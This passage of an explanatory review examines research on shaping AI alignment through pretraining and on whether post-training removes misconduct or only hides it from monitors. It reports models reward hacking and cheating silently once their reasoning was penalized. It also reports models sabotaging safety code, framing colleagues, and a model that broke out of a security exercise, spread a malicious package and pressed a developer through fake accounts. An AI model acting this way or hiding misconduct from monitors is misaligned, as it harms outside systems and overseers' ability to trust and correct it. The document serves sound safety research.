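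*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a different treatment, starting it at different points in pretraining. The treatment used the methods from *Safety Pretraining*, which rewrite harmful pages, turn the worst into refusals and insert warning tags. The models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. One received the treated text from the start, others received it after training only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, and the last trained only on safe text throughout.

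The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated the answers and whether they had fine-tuned the model further. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% complied least with harmful requests, and the model trained only on safe text complied most. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With Safe Beam Search, which discards drafts likely to lead to the warning tag, starting immediately worked best. Safe and harmful text were also more cleanly separated in the internal activity of models that started early, which would help the search discard the right drafts.

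There was an exception even with Safe Beam Search, where models that started at 20% or 60% resisted automatically optimized attack prompts better than those at either extreme.

The amount of treated text and its timing vary together here too, because a model that starts at 60% receives only 40% as much treated text as one that starts at once. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. If only the amount mattered, starting immediately would always have been best. This is a reasonable argument that timing matters, but it doesn't show how much. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give models the same amount of treated text at different times.

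Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn much from safety examples, just as people usually learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars. But in their own results with Safe Beam Search, the tags worked better on most tests the earlier they appeared in training, which is a reason not to rely on that comparison.

### Documents about reward hacking

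*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, describes a related 2025 experiment at Anthropic on a single behavior, reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way developers score it. The researchers continued the pretraining of several models on invented documents about Claude. One set described a Claude that always reward hacks, and the other a Claude that never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples of it.

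The first set raised the largest model's rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while the second lowered it from 4.7% to 3.5%. In a version of Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the rate was 4.1% to begin with, 7.2% after the first set, and 2.9% after the second. But one other model showed no increase after the first set, and the smallest showed no decrease after the second, possibly because it struggled to stay on task.

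Hu and colleagues then put the Haiku versions through several kinds of realistic post-training, which almost entirely removed the worst effects. Attempts to overwrite the code that graded the model's programs fell to zero or close to it, and an increase in deception survived only one kind of post-training, at 1.5% compared with 0.1%. However, there was little overwriting for post-training to remove, because the model had attempted it in 0.09% of cases after minimal training that rewarded only the format of answers.

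Milder effects lasted longer. Models trained on documents about Claude cheating still hacked slightly more after every kind of post-training, though some of the differences may be due to chance. Several models also remained either more likely or less likely to agree with a user's politics, depending on the documents, with no clear pattern across post-training methods. The researchers applied supervised training and reinforcement learning separately, and they expect that using both in sequence, as developers do, would remove more of these effects.

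Another test suggests that post-training can hide the documents' effects without removing them, and that the documents can still influence what a model learns next. After supervised training, none of the models reasoned much about maximizing reward. The researchers then rewarded them for solutions that included cheating. All of them cheated more, but those that had trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

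The training text was more concentrated than in ordinary pretraining, where claims about a behavior are scattered among other web text. The models trained three times on 92 to 150 million tokens about one behavior, immediately before post-training, and most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens. Results from Tice and colleagues suggest that text placed late in pretraining has an especially strong effect.

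### Whether further training brings old behavior back

Effects that post-training has suppressed could return when a developer or user trains the model again. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models have a built-in tendency to return to their pretrained behavior, which they call elasticity. They compare the data from pretraining and post-training to two springs joined end to end. When something pulls on the pair, the weaker spring stretches more, and a smaller dataset makes a weaker spring:

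size of dataset 1 × change in fit to dataset 1 = size of dataset 2 × change in fit to dataset 2

Tice and colleagues trained their models on nearly 140 times as much text before post-training as in supervised fine-tuning. By this rule, a disturbance that made one of these models slightly worse at predicting its pretraining text would damage its fit to the fine-tuning text nearly 140 times as much. But the derivation treats all the data as a single pool and ignores the order in which the model receives it, which is a serious omission if late text has more influence than early text.

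In experiments, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points during fine-tuning and trained each copy to imitate the answers of another. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one was easier than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. The difference in loss ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to about 30% (0.2268 against 0.3229). However, a later copy has also trained on more data, which may simply make it better at imitation.

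They then fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, followed by 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers behaved better at first, but their behavior worsened faster before leveling off. The initial decline was also steeper in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. A quick decline doesn't establish that a model is returning to its pretrained state, because unsafe answers teach unsafe behavior directly and a model that starts with a better score can lose more of it.

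Tice and colleagues tried a milder intervention, training their finished models further on 728 million tokens of programming examples and multiple-choice questions unrelated to safety. Misaligned choices stayed at about their post-training level, regardless of the pretraining text. The added data was equal to nearly a fifth of the fine-tuning data, so elasticity should have moved the models somewhat back toward their pretrained behavior. Models may revert only when the new training opposes what post-training taught.

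When the researchers fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all four showed emergent misalignment. No pretraining text consistently protected against it. The model pretrained with documents about aligned AI had the best scores beforehand, and its good tendencies had survived ordinary post-training and harmless further training. But a narrow set of bad examples overcame them, and the model recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

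### Larger models and longer post-training

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a larger model with more demanding post-training. Researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens about aligned AI and another copy on the same number about misaligned AI. A third copy received neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, with no safety training.

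On the original two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and all three did better overall. The gaps were smaller still in the scenarios without matching documents.

On tests less similar to the training documents, the differences mostly disappeared. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents did about equally well on seven chat tests, with two exceptions, one favoring each model. Both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents. When the models were tested as agents, including on programming tasks they could pass only by cheating, their average results did not differ significantly. Further reinforcement learning improved behavior on most of the chat tests, although none of it targeted safety.

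These results weaken the case that pretraining text has lasting effects, since the effects faded without anyone trying to correct them. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have helped by making questions of alignment more prominent in training. This is close to the argument for keeping bad text in the training data. OpenAI also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, and that adding the documents earlier might work better. Geodesic Research, the nonprofit behind the original study, now thinks long reinforcement learning for capabilities may be the most critical source of misalignment, and aims to find starting tendencies that survive it.

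*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the effects persist in some cases and vanish in others. The experiment used models of up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One model trained on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow a charter based on fairness, and another on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew. Both then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two rules gave the same answer. In test cases where the rules conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

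The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite rule. The first model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. At most 80,000 tokens of examples had more effect than 190 million tokens of documents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the larger dataset always has the greater effect. However, adherence to the charter fell more than adherence to profit, as elasticity would predict if ordinary pretraining text already favors saving money.

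Midtraining documents therefore seem to matter most where post-training doesn't settle how the model should behave. This fits the results of Tice and colleagues, whose safety examples contained little to contradict documents about deception or power. It is also somewhat reassuring, because a few well-chosen post-training examples might undo the influence of harmful text, though developers would have to know which situations to cover.

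Descriptions also had less effect when nobody demonstrated the behavior. Baines and colleagues gave models charter documents covering seven rules, then fine-tuned the models on examples of only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter model. These gains shrank when the researchers removed examples of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. The documents' effect on another model's choices fell from 34 points to 8 when reinforcement learning replaced supervised examples. The experiments mostly used one run each and an artificial task, and developers may have better unpublished methods.

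The documents may also work better for ideas that are new to a model. *Shallow Beliefs* found that documents could predictably steer later learning when they introduced a new association, but not when they had to replace an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI. The documents that failed to prevent emergent misalignment still got models to speak favorably of reward hacking. Invented trading charters don't have to replace an old association, so experiments like the one with the clerks may overstate how easily documents can change a tendency that ordinary text has already established.

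Anthropic has reported a more favorable result. According to Baines and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude improved its behavior as an agent in situations outside the training data, and that the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning. Some of the difference may be because these documents explained principles, while OpenAI's mostly told stories about particular choices.

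Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that Anthropic now thinks Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test mainly because of internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival. Anthropic started from the misconduct and looked back for a cause, as the early studies of abusive parents did. OpenAI started from the exposure instead, and tested its models on a version of the same blackmail scenario. The model trained on documents about misaligned AI did worse than the one trained on documents about aligned AI, but no worse than the one trained on neither. Claude is a different model, and its pretraining included decades of fiction instead of one batch of invented documents, so Anthropic may still be right. To find out, it would have to train a version of Claude without the text about evil AI and put it through the same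 test.

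## Whether correction removes misconduct or hides it

Post-training can override much of what a model learned earlier, at least as measured by tests. But a model can do better on a test either because it misbehaves less often or because its misbehavior now takes a form the test doesn't detect.

### Two models with the same conduct

A model's recorded rate of misconduct depends partly on how much of it someone detects, as with the agency records in Widom, Czaja and DuMont's study. Suppose two models each cheat on 100 of 1,000 programming tasks. One usually mentions the cheating in its written reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning catches 80 cases. The other rarely mentions it, and the monitor catches 20. The second model's recorded rate is a quarter of the first's, although both cheat equally often.

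Correction can change both how often a model misbehaves and how often a monitor catches it. If a model cheats on 100 tasks, a monitor that detects 80% of cheating will catch 80 cases. If training halves the cheating to 50 tasks but also halves the detection rate to 40%, the monitor will catch 20. The developer will see cheating fall by 75% when it actually fell by 50%.

A model can go through many thousands of rounds of scoring by the same detector, and it may learn what the detector looks for. If developers train a model against a detector and then use that detector to measure the result, they will neither penalize nor count any misconduct it misses.

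The number of known incidents also depends on how widely people search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The search had covered about 141,000 test records but missed some others in which the model also had internet access, including one with a fourth incident, from January. A later search of 481 million records found no others as serious.

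Correction hides misconduct only if the misconduct continues where nobody detects it. A model that could still write an insult but never does isn't hiding anything, and neither were the children in Bandura's experiment who had learned to attack the doll but held back. A model can also behave well in every situation its developers test and still misbehave, as openly as before, in one they don't.

### What DPO left in place

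The classic evidence that correction can be shallow comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They used DPO to reduce abusive output from a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, then examined the model's internals to see what had changed.

Part of each layer in such a model adds up many fixed vectors, each with its own trigger:

output = Σ *s*(*x* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

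Here *x* is the model's current internal activity, *k*ᵢ is the pattern that triggers vector *v*ᵢ, and *s* turns the strength of the match into a weight. The researchers trained a probe to recognize toxic comments and used it to find vectors that made abusive words more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's activity made its output less toxic, so the vectors influenced what it wrote.

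Training with DPO on only about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts known to draw out extreme abuse. Yet the toxic vectors, like the model's other parameters, had barely changed. Tiny changes across many layers had shifted *x* so that it triggered the toxic vectors less. If a vector's weight falls from 2 to 0.2, for example, it contributes a tenth as much to the output, but the vector itself is intact.

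Lee and colleagues then restored the model's original level of toxicity with a small change to its parameters, without making its writing less fluent. They suspect that DPO's changes are small and scattered because it penalizes drift from the original model. This penalty is meant to preserve useful abilities, but it may also preserve harmful ones.

Results from GPT-2 are weak evidence about current models, but traces of the old behavior also remained in later experiments with other methods and larger models. Examples include Wang and colleagues' retraining of a misaligned GPT-4o and the attempt to make a bilingual model forget Korean.

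Most of this evidence concerns how a model behaves after someone modifies it again, which matters most for open-weight models. For a model on a company's own servers, it matters more whether the model misbehaves without further changes.

### Good behavior in conversation and misconduct as an agent

The best-known case of a correction that worked in one setting and failed in another comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025). The researchers gave versions of a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, some through further training on invented documents and others through the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on programming tasks that allowed these cheats and that Anthropic had used in real training.

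After the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users, and tried to sabotage code when working as an agent, including code for research on AI safety.

The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled chatbot conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well on tests with similar prompts but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it worked with software tools.

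A test made up mostly of conversations would miss much of this. If a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations and 40% of agentic tasks, its rate on a test that is 90% conversations is 4.9%. If customers then use it for agentic tasks 80% of the time, its rate in use is about 32%. This gap can arise without the model concealing anything, because the developers tested it on a different mix of tasks from the one customers give it.

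More varied safety training reduced the agentic misconduct, and so did inoculation, in which the researchers told the model during reinforcement learning that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to broad misalignment. When they told it not to cheat, it started cheating later but ended up more misaligned, presumably because cheating now also meant disobeying.

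### A repetition with open models

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the first part of this work on models whose parameters are public. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In one version, they trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents describing three ways to cheat, then rewarded them for passing programming tests that could be cheated in those ways.

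Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models failed to. The researchers ran six tests of misalignment on each Olmo model. Here are the results of the four with the clearest scores, along with the average of all six:

| Model and training run | Betley and colleagues' questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
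|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 3 32B, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 5.7% |

The measured rate of misconduct depends heavily on the test. The first model misbehaved 2.5% of the time on the first set of questions, but it would frame a colleague in 65% of cases. The framing test alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the model's average misconduct rate.

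For comparison, the researchers trained other copies in the same way but with the loopholes closed. The smaller Olmo model still became slightly more misaligned, so cheating can't account for all of its score. Golechha and colleagues describe the spread of misconduct as inconsistent overall. When the prompt also described the cheats, the largest gpt-oss model became significantly *less* misaligned.

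The models also sometimes cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. A model would work toward an honest solution in its reasoning and then submit a cheat. This happened more often when training included a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. The rewards depended only on the test results and the format of the reasoning, so a model can apparently cheat without mentioning it even if it never lost reward for mentioning cheating.

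### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Penalizing a model's written reasoning makes the model more likely to cheat without mentioning it there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any released model.

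*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms connected with cheating became 61% less frequent, but the share of cheating that happened without any mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Features of the solutions that usually go with cheating became 26% more common.

The rise in the silent share would not be alarming by itself, because it could happen even if the penalty only reduced open cheating. Of every 100 cheating solutions at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were open. If the penalty had eliminated 78% of the open ones and left the silent ones alone, cheating would have fallen by more than two-thirds, to about 31 solutions, and 36% of those would be silent.

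The 26% rise suggests a worse outcome, if those features measure cheating well. The 100 cheating solutions would have become 126, about 46 of them silent and 80 open. Silent cheating would have quadrupled, while open cheating fell by only a tenth. The 61% drop would then mostly reflect how often the model used certain words, not how many solutions it cheated on. A monitor that counted those words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

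Google also examined a comparable run in which whatever assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But Google compared only two runs, and the exact percentages may not hold for other models. Google cites this result to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

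A model's ability to hide misconduct from such a monitor depends partly on how well it can control its written reasoning. According to Cheng, Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test for it did not yet exist.

### Reasoning that misled a monitor

The most serious incident Anthropic disclosed involved Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. The model was told that it had no internet access during a security exercise, but a configuration error had left access open. The model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

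Throughout, the model's reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic first took this as evidence of what the model believed, but later concluded that it should not have relied on the model's own account. Its researchers had restarted the model from various points in the record after editing the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the network was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

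When separate copies of the model were shown the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, they were much more likely to recognize a real system. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly, but its reasoning during the task favored whichever interpretation let it continue.

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight in any of the four incidents. Even so, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards to flag reckless behavior would have missed this incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. A different monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behavior in tests. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

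### Better training or better recognition of tests

When Anthropic recreated the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the lower rate may not mean the correction succeeded.

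A model that recognizes a test might behave better because it is being tested, which would make 30% too low, or act more freely because nobody can get hurt, which would make 30% too high. Mythos 5 also called its surroundings simulated when they weren't, so we can't tell from the newer models' statements how they would act on a real network.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations. In one case, it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models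 behaved better because their training had improved or because they were aware of being evaluated.

### Corrections that generalize

Suspicion of good results goes too far if critics take every good score as proof of hidden misconduct, because then no result could count in a model's favor. Supporters of correction can reasonably ask for evidence that a particular improvement is not real.

Researchers have also found improvements that extended beyond the training. The AI agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study reduced all ten failures on tests that the agents had never seen. MacDiarmid and colleagues' varied safety training reduced the agentic misconduct that training on chat prompts had left in place. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning made biased reasoning less common on a test it had kept out of training. Biased reasoning has also generally become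 less common across its released models, although the company could not identify what caused it in Mythos 5.

These results are hard to explain if correction only teaches a model to pass one particular test. They are weaker evidence against more general concealment, because a model that recognizes tests might behave better on all of them, including new ones. The methods in these studies, which show a model how to behave well or explain away the cheating, as inoculation does, also create less incentive to cheat silently than penalizing the model whenever it mentions cheating, as happened in Google's accident.

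### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers now rely on such evidence when deciding whether a model is safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It claims that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Among its limitations, it lists the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misconduct confined to certain situations is harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

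METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

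Jurkovic and colleagues based this fairly light review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Doubt about whether an assessment can detect dangerous models affects how much a pass should reassure us. Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, and 95% of the safe ones pass, which is 76 models. If the assessment misses 10% of the dangerous models, 2 of them also pass, and a model that passes has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. If it misses 60%, 12 pass, and the chance is 13.6%. Passing the second assessment should reassure us only a little, since the chance was 20% before testing.

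METR's main reason for agreeing will also weaken with time. A model that is too limited to cause a catastrophe is safe even if correction only hid its misconduct, but more capable models won't have that protection.

### How to tell removal from concealment

To tell whether correction removed misconduct or hid it, researchers have to estimate the monitor's detection rate as well as the recorded rate of misconduct. One way is to mix known cases of misconduct into the material the monitor reviews and count how many it finds. If it finds 40 of 50, its detection rate for cases of that kind is about 80%. But the planted cases must resemble the real ones, which is hard to ensure if nobody knows what the real ones look like.

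Another way to estimate the total number of cases is to use two detectors that work differently, such as one that reads the reasoning and one that checks the finished work. Suppose the first finds 40 cases, the second finds 30, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The second detector found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it finds 30% of all cases, there are about 100 in total, of which the two detectors together found only 58. This estimate will be too low if the same cases are hard for both to find. Widom, Czaja and DuMont's combination of agency files, parents' admissions and offspring's reports was valuable for a similar reason, because a flaw in one source need not affect the others.

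Researchers can also compare how a model behaves when it has reason to think it is being tested with how it behaves when it has no such reason. If a correction removed the misconduct, the model should behave well in both cases. The comparison is more convincing if it covers both conversations and agentic work and includes at least one detector that was never used in training. When the correction was meant to remove knowledge or an ability, researchers can also test whether the corrected model relearns it faster than a model that never had it.
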